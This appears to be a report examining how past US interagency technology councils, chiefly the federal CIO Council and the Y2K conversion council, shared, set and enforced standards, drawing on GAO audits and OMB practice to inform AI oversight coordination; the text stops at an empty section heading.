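# What past interagency technology councils reveal about coordinating AI oversight

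## What an interagency council is and what powers it can have

An interagency council is a standing body of officials from several government agencies who coordinate their agencies' shared work. Members keep their own jobs and answer to their own agency heads. The United States government has set up such councils for technology since the 1980s, covering computers, data, network security and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The best known is the Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council, created in 1996, which brings together the officials who run the large agencies' computer systems.

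Councils are needed because of how the government is organized. *Interagency Councils*, by Brockelman and Mader, two officials who worked with such councils, describes the government as a federation of departments that each have their own mission, budget and culture and tend to go their own way unless something makes them cooperate. Congress writes separate statutes for each agency and oversees them through separate committees. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 study *Interagency Collaborative Arrangements and Activities* traces part of the problem to those committees, because agencies can end up with contradictory tasks when committee jurisdictions overlap.

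AI crosses all of these lines. A veterans' hospital, a tax office and a bank regulator could use the same language model under three different sets of laws, with nobody in charge of the model itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies 94 government-wide AI requirements in laws, executive orders and guidance, and ten executive branch groups with some role in AI oversight. Most of the ten groups exist to advise or coordinate, and GAO lists no power to penalize an agency among the duties of any of them.

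### Who creates a council and who sits on it

Congress can create an interagency council by statute, and a president can create one by executive order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agency budgets and issues management rules, can create one by memorandum. Congress created the Chief Financial Officers Council in a 1990 act, and President Clinton created the National Science and Technology Council by executive order in 1993. OMB director Vought (2025) announced in the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* that OMB would convene and chair a council on agencies' use of AI.

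The choice of legal basis matters mostly for how long the council lasts. An executive order is a presidential directive to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without asking Congress. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 placed more than 100 requirements on agencies, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. OMB can replace its own memoranda just as easily. Vought's memorandum replaced one from March 2024. Only Congress can repeal a statute, but statutes sometimes include a sunset, a date or event at which the legal authority ends unless it is renewed. OMB's duty to convene the AI council has a sunset, which GAO recorded as five years.

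Many of the bodies in this field are chief-officers councils, whose members all hold the same post in different agencies, such as chief information officer or chief financial officer. According to Brockelman and Mader, members come from the 24 largest agencies, and the head of the matching management office at OMB usually chairs the council, often with a career agency official as vice chair. But the director of the government's personnel agency chairs the council for personnel chiefs. Since 2010, a small office at the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency, has provided the councils' staff support.

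A council's ability to carry out its plans depends partly on its members' rank. A chief information officer who agrees to a plan in a meeting still has to secure the money for it from their own agency. The President's Management Council consists mainly of deputy secretaries, who run their departments day to day and are better placed to do what they agree to. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2012) lists questions for anyone designing an interagency group, including whether the participants can commit their agency's resources.

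The Congressional Research Service distinguished collaboration, in which rough equals take part more or less by choice, from coordination, in which a lead official has formal authority to direct the others. Most councils are collaborative, so nobody is in charge and members are free to contribute little or nothing. Even a lead official with formal authority may lack the resources to make the others comply. The strongest example of formal authority is the Director of National Intelligence, to whom Congress gave powers over budgets and personnel across the intelligence agencies. No chief-officers council has comparable powers.

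### What OMB can lend

What a chief-officers council often does have is a chair from OMB, and OMB has two strong levers over agencies.

One source of power is the budget. *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)* (Riccard, Brass and Schwemle, 2023) describes the yearly cycle. OMB sends agencies instructions on what to include in their budget requests. Agency heads submit the requests, OMB's budget staff review them and prepare options, agencies may appeal, and the president's proposal then goes to Congress. OMB still has control over the money after Congress approves it, because OMB releases it in legally binding portions, often quarterly. It can also attach footnotes to a portion, which can withhold the money until the agency takes a particular step.

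In *The President's Budget as a Source of Agency Policy Control* (2016), the legal scholar Pasachoff identified seven ways OMB uses the budget process to steer agencies. The most relevant to councils is what Pasachoff called the budget-nexus lever, in which OMB ties a management initiative to the budget so that an agency that ignores the initiative weakens its own request. In its instructions at the time, OMB told agencies that requests grounded in the Obama administration's program for evidence-based policy were more likely to receive full funding. Congress went further for information technology. The U.S. Code allows the OMB director to take "any action that the Director considers appropriate" to hold an agency head accountable for technology spending, including recommending a smaller or larger budget.

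OMB's other tool is the memorandum, in which it tells agency heads what they must do. Agencies have a duty to comply because they are part of the executive branch. Vought addressed the 2025 AI memorandum to every executive department and agency, including independent regulators, and told them that they "must follow" its detailed requirements. OMB also made clear that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by an agency's faulty AI system gains no legal claim from it, and the pressure to comply has to come from inside the government.

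When OMB chairs a council, the members can work out a rule among themselves, and OMB can then issue it under its own authority or write it into the budget instructions. The Chief Financial Officers Council works roughly this way. Riccard and colleagues called it a consultative body that passes on the agencies' views and helps draft some policies, while OMB issues the final text.

The authority a council borrows from its chair has limits. The official who chairs the financial officers' council runs an office that had 16 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2022, while the OMB offices that examine agency budgets had 215. Those budget examiners work agency by agency, and Pasachoff warned that they may fail to coordinate with OMB's management offices, so that agencies receive conflicting instructions. A council's chair may need to persuade OMB's budget staff before an agency's funding is at stake.

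Cutting a budget is also a clumsy punishment, because an agency that loses money for failing to comply may then lack the means to comply. The political scientist Terry Moe, whom Pasachoff cites, made this point about Congress, but it also applies to OMB.

### Sharing, setting and enforcing

A council can share a standard by circulating it as advice, set it by deciding the rule, or enforce it by penalizing those who break the rule. To see how these powers differ, suppose the standard requires agencies to test every AI system before using it, and one council member comes from a benefits agency that is about to buy software to flag suspicious claims.

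If the council can only share information, it publishes a testing guide, perhaps with a template and an account of how another agency caught a serious error in time. The benefits agency's representative takes the guide back, and the agency head decides whether to adopt it. The guide can help an agency that wants to test its software but doesn't know how, though it does much less for one that knows how and would rather launch on time.

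GAO's record suggests that agencies can be slow to follow advice. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies. By July 2025, it reported, three agencies had carried out four of them. An auditor's recommendation differs from a council's guide, and the change of administration in January 2025 may have made some of the advice less pressing. But agencies have a similarly weak incentive to follow either one, since they lose little by doing nothing.

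If the council sets the standard, it decides what counts as a test. It might require the benefits agency to run the software on a thousand of its own past claims, use testers who did not build the product, and record the errors for each group of claimants. One rule then replaces 24 separate ones. To make the rule mandatory itself, the council needs binding authority, the legal power to issue decisions that agencies or firms must follow. A council without that power can agree on the text and ask OMB to issue it. Under a halfway arrangement, usually called comply or explain, the benefits agency may refuse to follow the rule but must give its reasons in writing.

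If the council enforces its rule, an agency that skips the test faces a penalty. OMB, acting on the council's rule, could withhold the agency's software funding until the test results arrive. A lead agency, which is a member that has its own legal powers and carries out the council's decisions, might refuse to let the untested software connect to a network it controls. In both cases the council relies on another body's power. This is common enough that it is useful to find out, for any council, who would impose the penalty.

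Enforcement also depends on knowing whether agencies have complied. If the only proof of testing is a form that the benefits agency fills in about itself, OMB may be unable to tell a careless agency from a careful one. In 2023, GAO examined agencies' own inventories of about 1,200 current and planned AI uses and found some of the data incomplete or inaccurate.

OMB's rule for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people, falls somewhere between setting rules and enforcing them. Under the 2025 memorandum, an agency must stop using such a system if it cannot control the risks. That is a serious penalty on paper, but the agency that wants the system is also the one that has to notice the problem and shut the system off.

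Giving a council the power to punish agencies may also discourage officials from sharing what goes wrong. They will probably talk more freely about a failed test with colleagues who cannot cut their funding.

### An agency's AI and a company's AI

AI oversight includes both governing how agencies use AI and governing what private firms build and sell. A council that can do one may be useless for the other.

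OMB can oversee agencies' use of AI because agencies need its support for their budgets and have to follow its memoranda. Companies that train AI models don't submit budgets to OMB or take orders from it. Vought's 2025 memorandum applies to AI that agencies develop, use or acquire. It explicitly excludes regulatory actions aimed at anyone else's use of AI, and AI that is part of national security systems.

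The government generally cannot bind a private firm unless Congress has passed a statute giving some agency power over that firm's conduct. A council can help regulators agree on a common approach or divide the work, but the legal force comes from the regulators' statutes. OMB's regulatory office reviews agencies' significant draft rules before publication and can press for changes, but it cannot give an agency a legal power that Congress has not granted.

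Purchasing links the two jobs. When the government buys AI, it can write conditions into the contract, and firms that want the sale will meet them. An executive order requires agencies to put terms on "unbiased AI principles" into contracts for large language models, and OMB's list of memoranda on the White House website includes one on those principles from December 2025. Firms that don't sell to the government can ignore these conditions, so the testing rule in the invented example could reach the company that sells claims software to the benefits agency, but not one that sells the same software only to private insurers.

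### How to tell whether a council mattered

In this report, a council has influence when an agency or firm changes its conduct in a way it would not have without the council. Judging influence in each case requires establishing what the founding text empowered the council to do, what the council then did, whether agencies or firms changed their conduct, and whether something other than the council explains the change.

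The last is the hardest. Suppose that a year after the council publishes its testing guide, 20 of the 24 agencies test their AI systems, up from five. The guide might be the reason, but it's also possible that Congress required tests that year, software vendors began including test results with their products, or a newspaper report on a disastrous untested system alarmed agencies. Smaller agencies outside the council offer a useful but imperfect comparison. If they started testing at the same pace, the council probably had little effect.

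Meetings held and guides published are weak evidence of a council's effect because they belong to the second step, what the council did. A council can meet every month for a decade while its members' agencies carry on as before. Annual reports are full of these measures because they are the easiest to count. Brockelman and Mader wrote that problems such as cybersecurity "can be effectively driven only through" the councils. They were serving officials who ran or supported the councils, and they gave no example of an agency that had acted differently as a result. Their account is therefore poor evidence of what councils achieve, though it is good evidence of how they work.

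Better evidence is scarce. In 2011 the Congressional Research Service found no systematic, long-term comparison of interagency arrangements and gave reasons why one would be hard to make. The bodies have different purposes, so no single measure suits them all. Success is often partial, and outside events affect the results. An agency and an outside auditor may also judge the same arrangement differently.

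Some influence leaves few traces. Agency officials often anticipate what OMB wants and build it into their plans before anyone asks, as Pasachoff noted, and much of the bargaining over budgets happens in private. A record with no penalties could mean that nobody enforced the rule, or that the threat of a penalty was enough to make agencies comply.

Councils can also influence OMB. Chief officers use their councils to object to OMB's drafts, and if they get a testing rule softened before OMB issues it, the council has weakened the standard that every agency follows. The council would still look productive that year if judged by its number of meetings and guides.

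## The Chief Information Officers Council, 1996 to 2026

President Clinton created the CIO Council in July 1996, a few months after Congress changed how the government manages its computers. Under the Brooks Act of 1965, the General Services Administration (GSA) had been in charge of buying them. In early 1996, Congress replaced that act with what is now called the Clinger-Cohen Act, which made agency heads responsible for their own information technology (IT) and required the large agencies to appoint CIOs. Three months before the new system took effect, GCN (1996), a trade newspaper on government computing, reported that only five of the 15 Cabinet agencies had named a CIO.

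The Clinger-Cohen Act did not call for a council. President Clinton set one up on his own initiative, just as the government gave up central control over computer purchases.

### From executive order to statute

President Clinton created the Chief Information Officers Council in 1996 through Executive Order 13011, *Federal Information Technology*, published in the Federal Register. Its members were the CIOs and deputy CIOs of 28 agencies, two representatives of other agencies, and a few officials from the White House and from two smaller technology boards created by the same order. OMB's deputy director for management chaired the council, and the members elected an agency CIO as vice chair.

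Clinton gave the council only an advisory role. It was to develop recommendations on federal IT policy, share good ideas, look for chances to cooperate and advise OMB. Agency heads had to seek its advice and take part in its work, but they did not have to follow the advice or explain why they refused. Clinton left decisions to officials who already had legal powers. The OMB director would evaluate major IT investments during the budget review, and the secretary of commerce would handle technical standards after "taking into consideration" recommendations from the council and others.

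That September, Government Executive (1996), a magazine for federal managers, reported that the council would "make overall federal IT policy", but the order only allowed it to develop recommendations for that policy.

In December 2002 Congress wrote the council into law in the E-Government Act. Four years later, President Bush rescinded the Clinton order that had created the council. According to Nextgov's *Bush rescinds order that created CIO Council* (2006), an OMB spokeswoman said the 2002 act already contained the order's key provisions, while Paul Brubaker, a consultant, thought the administration might be giving itself room to eliminate the council. The council carried on under the 2002 act, without which Bush's action would have abolished it.

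### Seven functions, none of them a power to decide

The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* gives the council seven functions, and the verbs in them settle how much authority it has.

The council is responsible for recommending information management policies and requirements to the OMB director. If its members wanted every agency to test AI systems before using them, they could draft a rule and send it to the director, who could issue it, rewrite it or ignore it.

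It is to *share* experiences, ideas and best practices, which any group of officials could do without a statute.

One of the council's functions is to help the administrator of OMB's Office of Electronic Government, the official now known as the Federal CIO, find and coordinate projects that involve several agencies. The council has no projects of its own under this function.

The council is to promote common measures of how well agencies manage their information. Its members can encourage an agency to adopt them, but the agency can keep its own.

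The other three functions all begin with *work with*. The council works with the government's personnel office on hiring and training IT staff, with the Archivist of the United States on how IT systems can comply with records law, and with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on technical standards for federal computers. This last function comes closest to standard-setting, but here too the council develops recommendations, while NIST develops the standards and the secretary of commerce issues them.

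Congress wrote that the council's functions "include" these seven, so the council can take on other work, but adding an item to its agenda does not give it authority over an agency. The statute clearly covers sharing standards, and it lets the council help other bodies set them. It contains nothing on enforcing them.

The council has sometimes claimed a larger role. *About CIOC*, a page on its website, says that the council and the Federal CIO "establish standards" for measuring the success of all agency programs. The same page lists five of the council's seven statutory functions. One of the two it omits is the work with NIST, which most clearly shows the limits on the council's role in standards.

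The Federal CIO, who leads the council's activities on behalf of its chair, has somewhat more authority. Congress made that official responsible for overseeing agencies' enterprise architectures, the blueprints for how an agency's systems fit together. Under the U.S. Code, the Federal CIO also helps the OMB director set the policy framework within which NIST writes its standards. But most of the Federal CIO's duties, like the council's, are to "assist", "coordinate" or "sponsor". Congress did specify one means of ensuring compliance, which the council's section of the law lacks. The Federal CIO is to assist agencies in meeting standards that make technology usable by disabled people, and in ensuring compliance "through the budget review process and other means".

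### What the council did in its first four years

GAO first assessed the council in October 1997, when the council was 15 months old. In *Chief Information Officers*, testimony to a House subcommittee, senior GAO official Dodaro (1997) called the council "essentially an advisory body" that had to rely on OMB to turn its recommendations into policy. The council had met every month since its first meeting in September 1996 and had set up five committees, including one on the Year 2000 computer problem. It had discussed topics such as internet security and merging data centers, and had commented on OMB's proposed changes to rules on purchasing, privacy and paperwork.

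The council did not have a strategic plan. Dodaro compared it unfavorably with the Chief Financial Officers Council, which had become much more productive after adopting goals and reported its progress every year in a joint document with OMB. The CIOs seem to have agreed. At a planning day that October, they settled on five goals, including better security and sounder decisions about which systems to pay for. They also wanted to replace draft goals that were only about "promoting" and "supporting" things with commitments to specific results. Then, for the first time, OMB and the council jointly prepared OMB's yearly plan for managing federal information.

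A more serious weakness was that many members had duties besides managing information. The Clinger-Cohen Act requires that to be a CIO's primary duty, but CIOs at 15 of the 27 agencies GAO looked at had other responsibilities, often major ones such as finance, personnel or purchasing. Those 15 agencies accounted for about $19 billion of the nearly $27 billion the government planned to spend on IT that year. At five of them, including Justice and Veterans Affairs, the CIO was also the chief financial officer. The Defense Department's CIO was also the assistant secretary for command, control, communications and intelligence.

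Many CIOs also had little power within their own agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration was modernizing air traffic control at an expected cost of $34 billion, but its CIO was not responsible for the blueprint meant to make the new systems work together. Several offices shared that job, which led to incompatible and needlessly expensive systems. At the Internal Revenue Service, neither the CIO nor anyone else had enough authority to make the whole agency follow a common design. Both agencies were bureaus inside larger departments, so their CIOs did not sit on the council. But a department's CIO would have had to get bureaus like these to adopt any standard the council agreed on.

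GAO's *Chief Information Officers* (2000), testimony to a House subcommittee, credited the council with "positive developments" by March 2000. The council was working with the personnel office on special pay rates for hard-to-hire IT specialists. It had helped develop a web-based tool that gave agencies a standard format for reporting their IT budgets. It had also helped the administration track agencies' plans for protecting critical infrastructure.

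Both efforts were useful, and in each the council worked through a body that could act. The personnel office ran the pay system, and the budget format mattered because agencies already had to send their IT budgets to OMB. But neither example is strong evidence of influence. In 2000 the pay rates were still in development, and GAO expected that the reporting tool "should assist" agencies but had not yet seen it do so.

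The council's goals had made less difference on harder problems. It made security one of its five goals in 1997. Two years later, GAO reviewed its own audits and those of agencies' inspectors general and found that 22 of the largest agencies were not adequately protecting critical operations from computer attacks. Many agencies also still lacked working procedures for choosing and controlling IT projects, another of the council's goals. The council was not solely to blame, since Congress had given those duties to agency heads, but it is hard to find an agency in the record that fixed its security because the council asked it to.

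### Staff, money and the council in 2026

The council has never had much of an organization of its own. By law, GSA provides its administrative support. In its early years the council also borrowed people from elsewhere, and in its fiscal 2000 plan it thanked staff at OMB, the Treasury and GSA. By 2011 an executive committee made up of the chairs of its other committees was helping to manage the budget, according to an archived council page.

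GSA's Office of Executive Councils has supported the chief-officers councils since 2010. The CIO Council's *Office of Executive Councils* describes the office's job as coordinating "engagement and policy development" among them. GSA has kept the function under a slightly different name. The September 2025 charter of the CDO Council (2025), the equivalent body for chief data officers, refers to an Executive Councils Team in GSA's office for shared solutions.

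GSA receives the money through transfers. In its fiscal 2025 budget request, GSA recorded transfers of $32 million in 2023 and expected the same in 2024 and 2025. That sum covered all the councils and the administration's cross-agency priority goals, targets that several agencies share. According to an earlier GSA request, the shared solutions office collects the funds and chooses initiatives in coordination with OMB, so OMB has a say in what the councils spend as well as in what becomes of their advice. The $32 million is well under a tenth of one percent of federal IT spending.

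Participation in the CIO Council is fairly relaxed. In *Chief Information Officers Council (CIOC)*, an entry in a handbook for new CIOs, the council writes that CIOs of the 24 large agencies "are invited and encouraged to participate", although the statute makes them members. They can send representatives to the monthly meetings, where the council discusses priorities, best practices and obstacles to carrying out IT policy. A separate council of chief information security officers advises both OMB and the CIO Council, which is itself an advisory body.

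In 2026 the council was still active and had taken up AI. One of its published priorities is that every federal employee should have access to basic AI tools for tasks such as analyzing documents. Others include buying commercial products before building custom ones, sharing services between agencies and cutting needless requests for data. None of the priorities has a deadline. The council says it "promotes" one approach, "champions" another and "supports" a third, the kind of language its members had wanted to drop in 1997. The Federal CIO also chairs a separate council on agencies' use of AI.

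In mid-2026 the CIO Council's *Leadership & Members* listed Gregory Barbaccia as Federal CIO, with acting officials as his deputy and as the government's chief information security officer. Barbaccia left at the end of August to return to the software company Palantir. A month later, *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO* (Will and Alder, 2026) reported that the White House had chosen Farmer, the CIO of the Environmental Protection Agency, for the post.

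Farmer had already joined the board of the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to agencies' computer systems. The Federal CIO has a permanent seat on that board and can vote on the fund's spending, which the council as a body cannot do.

### Who enforced the rules on federal IT

The council had no power to make agencies follow IT rules, so that work fell to OMB, agency CIOs and Congress.

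OMB had the strongest tools but used them unevenly. Clinton's order told it to evaluate the risks and results of every major IT investment as part of the budget process, and agencies came to submit a yearly business case to OMB for each one. But OMB's scrutiny did not always lead agencies to act. In 2009 GAO found that agencies had never held the required selection review for half of the 24 projects it checked that OMB had identified as poorly planned. Departments' oversight boards had not reviewed 13 of 28 poorly performing projects. GAO's *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2011) cited these results when it reexamined what CIOs could do.

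OMB was also slow to press agencies about the CIO post. Soon after the Clinger-Cohen Act took effect, it reviewed the first appointments and objected to some CIOs who had too many other jobs or did not report to the agency head. A year later, OMB officials told GAO they still had some of the same concerns and would give agencies feedback during the next budget review. In 2011, 14 of the 30 CIOs GAO surveyed held at least one other position, and one held five. Eleven of the 14 said being CIO was their main job, so agencies were closer to complying with the law than the count suggests. Six of them thought the extra job helped them as CIO.

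The same survey gives the best picture of how much the council's members could deliver. Only 17 of the 30 CIOs reported to their agency head, as the law requires, although 28 said they had adequate access to them. Only nine agencies required the CIO to approve every IT investment in the budget, and 13 CIOs could not cancel funding for an IT project. The typical CIO stayed about two years, while GAO had earlier estimated that completing a major change in a large organization takes five to seven years.

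GAO nonetheless found no convincing evidence that CIOs needed new legal powers. Most of the CIOs agreed, and GAO concluded that the problem was how agencies applied existing law. The Defense Department disagreed and wanted Congress to clarify and strengthen the CIO's authority.

In December 2014, Congress passed the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA). It gave CIOs in the 24 large agencies the authority to approve their agency's IT budget request and to review and approve its IT contracts, though the law has only limited application to the Defense Department. It also required agencies to plan how to merge data centers, look for duplicate systems every year and publish how risky each major investment was. *Information Technology* (Harris, 2019), a GAO official's testimony to Congress, sorts the law's requirements into seven areas, all of which place duties on agencies,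 GSA or OMB, and none of which gives the council a role.

OMB issued guidance in June 2015 on carrying out the law. It set a "common baseline" of responsibilities for CIOs and other senior officials, and it required each agency to assess itself against the baseline and submit a plan for closing the gaps. A council of CIOs might have set a similar minimum, but OMB could make it a requirement.

In November 2015 the House committee that oversees federal operations, with GAO's help, began to publish a scorecard that graded the 24 agencies from A to F on how well they were carrying out FITARA. On the first scorecard, no agency got an A, two got a B, five a C, 14 a D and three an F. On the tenth, in the summer of 2020, all 24 agencies got at least a C for the first time.

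Agencies had a clear reason to care about the grades, because their CIOs could be called to a public hearing to explain a D, with other agencies' grades beside their own. The penalty was embarrassment, since the committee does not set agency budgets. The improvement in grades is evidence of change, but it should be treated with some caution. The committee added categories such as software licenses and cybersecurity over time, so grades from different years do not measure quite the same thing. An agency can also raise its grade by reporting better, even if its management stays the same. Some of the work also began before FITARA. OMB started its drive to merge data centers in 2010, four years before the law, and by August 2018 agencies attributed about $4.7 billion in savings to that drive.

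GAO's audits followed agencies on many of the same subjects. By June 2019 they had fully carried out 60 percent of the 1,277 recommendations on managing IT that GAO had made since fiscal 2010. Progress varied a great deal by subject, as the figures from Harris show:

| Subject of GAO's recommendations | Number made | Not carried out by June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Managing software licenses | 136 | 27 |
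| Merging data centers | 196 | 79 |
| CIOs' review of IT contracts | 39 | 23 |
| Defining the CIO's role | 27 | 27 |

Part of the difference is due to the age of the recommendations. GAO made those on software licenses in 2014 and those on the CIO's role in August 2018, only ten months before the count. The recommendations also ask for different kinds of change. An agency saves money when it merges data centers or stops paying for unused software, but giving its CIO authority over contracts means taking that authority away from someone else, often the head of a bureau with its own budget.

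### What GAO found in 2018

The last row of the table comes from GAO's *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2018), the most thorough test of whether agencies had given their CIOs the role that Congress intended. The report compared the written policies of the 24 large agencies with CIOs' responsibilities under federal law and OMB guidance. No agency's policies fully covered those responsibilities. Officials at most agencies said that their CIOs were doing the work even when no policy required it, but in GAO's survey the CIOs acknowledged that they were not always very effective at it.

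GAO traced part of the problem to OMB, whose guidance left out 12 of the responsibilities, especially those concerning the IT workforce. For nearly all of those 12, most agencies' policies were incomplete. Although Congress had already put these duties into law, agencies seem to have based their policies on OMB's guidance, so duties missing from the guidance tended to be missing from the policies too.

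This finding means that adding a sentence to OMB's guidance can change what many agencies write down, which matters for a council whose main formal function is to recommend policy to OMB. The finding also counts against the council, because Congress named the IT workforce as one of the council's subjects. If members pressed OMB to fill the gap, they had not succeeded by January 2025, when OMB told GAO that it planned to do so but had not started.

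GAO made one recommendation to each of the 24 agencies and three to OMB. GSA was the first agency to finish, in September 2019. GAO had closed only nine of the 24 agency recommendations by September 2022 and 15 by August 2025, seven years after the report. It accepted partial fixes, closing the Justice Department's recommendation when the department had fully addressed two of its gaps and partly addressed eight. Among the nine agencies whose recommendations were still open, the Treasury had not addressed 19 of its 28 gaps, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development had not addressed 16 of its 24.

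Only one of the three recommendations to OMB was closed, largely because of an executive order that President Trump signed while GAO was finishing its report. The order made CIOs members of any agency board with authority over IT.

By 2018, statutes, OMB guidance, yearly audits and a congressional scorecard backed the rules on CIOs, yet agencies still took years to comply. This makes it less surprising that the CIO Council failed to secure compliance by persuasion alone.

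### How good is the case for the council?

Defenders of the council can point first to the professional community it provides. CIOs come and go quickly, and a new one can learn from colleagues who have already met the same problem. Dodaro credited the financial officers' council with building such a community and expected the CIO Council to be similarly useful. Farmer described the same benefit for AI at an industry event in June 2026, saying that the council was reusing work agencies had already done and that there was no need to be "a trailblazer" on something other agencies had done 20 times.

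The argument is plausible, and a little sharing would be enough to justify the cost. One CIO told GAO in 2011 that buying software licenses for the whole agency at once had saved $200 million. If one other large agency had heard about the idea at a council meeting, copied it, and saved as much, that would have paid for all the councils and the cross-agency goals for about six years at their recent level of funding.

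But documented cases of an agency copying another in this way because of the council are hard to find. In April 2011 the council launched a website where agencies could post examples of good practice. Three months later it had ten case studies from ten agencies, though it may have grown since. The bigger obstacle was that agencies often had nothing to post. Nineteen of the 30 CIOs said their agency had no process for recording what it had learned.

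The 2011 survey contains one sign that the profession was getting stronger. Among the 27 agencies that GAO had also studied in 2004, the number of CIOs who had previously served as a CIO or deputy CIO rose from 12 to 18. A community that helped people move between agencies could explain the increase, but so could the passage of time, because the post was only eight years old in 2004 and there were fewer former CIOs to hire.

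The other defense is that the council improves OMB's rules by commenting on drafts before OMB issues them. The council has done this since its first year, and OMB has good reason to listen. The officials who run departments' systems have to carry out the rules, and they can spot a requirement that no agency could meet or two reports that require the same data. Such advice probably helped shape the standard format for IT budgets.

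The council's influence on OMB's rules is hard to judge from outside because members comment before the rules become public. Nobody has published a comparison of OMB's drafts with the final versions, so outsiders cannot tell what the council changed, or whether its members mostly made the rules more workable or mostly weakened them. In one case, early comment did not produce a complete rule, and OMB's guidance left out 12 responsibilities.

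OMB has occasionally tried to use the council to hold agencies to account. In August 2011 it issued a memorandum on CIOs' responsibilities, and the Federal CIO announced that agencies would report their progress through the CIO Council and the President's Management Council. GAO thought this reporting could be useful but criticized OMB for not requiring agencies to measure and report how fully their CIOs were exercising their authority. Without deadlines or measures, an agency could tell the council it was making progress without having to demonstrate it. In 2018 GAO found that no agency had complete policies on its CIO's responsibilities.

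Critics mainly complain that the council has had almost no effect on whether agencies follow the rules, and the record supports them. The government kept losing money on failed IT projects while the council met every month. The Defense Department canceled an Air Force logistics system in 2012 after spending more than $1 billion on it. The Coast Guard spent about $60 million over seven years on a health records system and ended up with no reusable software or equipment. Harris blamed such failures on poor management and on weak oversight by senior officials, particularly CIOs.

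The council had no authority to stop a project, so it would be unfair to blame it for these failures. They do suggest that advice and shared experience were not enough to prevent such failures. Where agencies clearly changed their conduct, as with data centers and software licenses, OMB or Congress had told them what to do, GAO had checked, and Congress had published the results. The council's best-documented contributions are smaller. It helped with a common budget format, worked on special pay rates, and gave OMB a group of experienced people to consult. On that evidence, the council is worth funding, mainly because its cost is low.

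A stronger council would still have depended on members who could carry out what they agreed to. The CIOs of three agencies did decide whether cloud services were safe enough for government use, but they did so on a separate board. An ordinary member's authority in their own agency remained uncertain. *New Memo Seeks to Bolster CIO Role in Gov't Agency Tech Acquisition* (Petersen, 2026) reports that Barbaccia issued a memo in February 2026 seeking a stronger role for CIOs in their agencies' technology purchases, more than 11 years after FITARA gave them the authority to approve those contracts.

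## The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, 1998 to 2000

In February 1998, when the CIO Council was less than two years old, President Clinton created a second council to deal with a single problem, known as Y2K, that the CIOs were already working on. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits and would read "00" as 1900 on January 1, 2000. A program that calculated ages or loan interest could then give wrong answers or stop running. Each repair was simple, but a great many were needed. John Koskinen, who led the new council, recalled in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020) that the Social Security Administration alone had more than 50 million lines of code to check.

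### Why the CIO Council was not enough

Officials from several agencies had been meeting about the Year 2000 problem since late 1995. In November 1996 their group became a committee of the CIO Council, which met monthly and shared methods for converting systems. OMB supervised the work but left each agency responsible for its own computers.

OMB's first quarterly report to Congress, in mid-1997, relied on agencies' self-reports. Only 21 percent of their most important systems were ready, yet no agency reported being behind schedule, according to Government Executive's *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (1997). For the second report, OMB judged the agencies' evidence itself and found too little progress at four of the 24 largest. Half of the 24 had missed the June deadline for listing their systems, according to Route Fifty's *OMB cracks 2000 whip, might suspend IT funds* (1997). In the third report,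 OMB put seven agencies in the lowest group.

The committee had no way to hurry the agencies, and much of the problem lay outside the government. Medicare paid claims through contractors with their own computers, and OMB reported that the government had limited legal means to influence those firms. Even a working federal payment system could fail to pay people if a state agency or a bank had not fixed its computers. No senior official worked on the problem full time. Sally Katzen, who led the effort, also ran the OMB office that reviews draft regulations.

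Representative Stephen Horn of California, who chaired the House subcommittee on government management, had been asking for more than two years for one person to be put in charge, according to Washington Technology's *Year 2000 Council Gets Thumbs-Up from Industry* (1998). Senator Robert Bennett asked for a Y2K "czar" in November 1997, and according to a later U.S. Senate account, Clinton acted three months afterward.

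### What Koskinen could and could not do

Clinton set up the council through Executive Order 13073, which the White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998) gives in full. The chair was an assistant to the president, the highest rank of White House aide, and reported to Clinton jointly with the OMB director at least quarterly. Agency heads had to give the Year 2000 problem the highest priority and provide the information and staff the chair asked for. Each department had to send an official with enough authority to commit its resources. Existing councils, including the CIO Council, had to help the chair on request.

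Clinton asked the chair to "oversee" agencies but did not give him power to set technical standards, cut budgets or give agencies orders. His influence therefore depended on access to the president and on OMB's cooperation. The executive order provided no money. Koskinen kept a small staff and could ask agencies to lend people.

Koskinen was well placed to get OMB's cooperation because he had been its deputy director for management until July 1997, a post that included chairing the CIO Council. Before starting, he described his new role as "coordinator, facilitator and catalyst" and promised not to take over agencies' work, according to Nextgov's *Council chair to be 'facilitator'* (1998).

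Koskinen visited every cabinet secretary and agency head and told them they could send anyone who knew the agency broadly and could make decisions on the spot. Many CIOs could not have met that standard. He also invited the independent regulators, such as the Federal Reserve and the Federal Communications Commission, which usually stay out of White House initiatives. All of them joined, and they brought legal powers over banks and phone companies that OMB did not have.

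At an early meeting the members listed 25 parts of the economy, from electricity to water treatment, where computer failures would do serious harm. For each one, the relevant agency set up a working group with the national trade associations. The Federal Reserve handled finance, and the Energy Department handled utilities and the oil and gas industry. By August 1998 there were 35 groups, according to OMB's *6th Quarterly Report* (1998). The groups shared information but had no authority to order firms to act.

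At first many firms wouldn't share information about their Year 2000 readiness. In January 1998 the Department of Health and Human Services asked more than 16,000 makers of medical and laboratory equipment whether their products would keep working. By May about 1,600 had replied, many of which made nothing electronic, according to OMB's *5th Quarterly Report* (1998). Companies' lawyers had warned that exchanging information with competitors might break antitrust law, and that an honest mistake in what they shared could bring a lawsuit.

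Koskinen told Congress that if it could do only one thing about Y2K, it should pass a law to limit these risks. Congress did so in October 1998. Large phone companies then said they would share what they knew with smaller ones, and power companies held regional conferences on faults and testing. The council credited the law with making companies more willing to share information, though its account is not neutral. Still, the law is the development most likely to have come later, or not at all, without Koskinen.

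The order set no end date for the council. In June 1999 Clinton added a center to monitor the changeover, and its staff, mostly on loan from agencies, worked around the clock over New Year. They resumed monitoring on February 29, because some programs might not recognize 2000 as a leap year. The council closed at the end of March 2000, as Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reported.

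### Where the pressure came from

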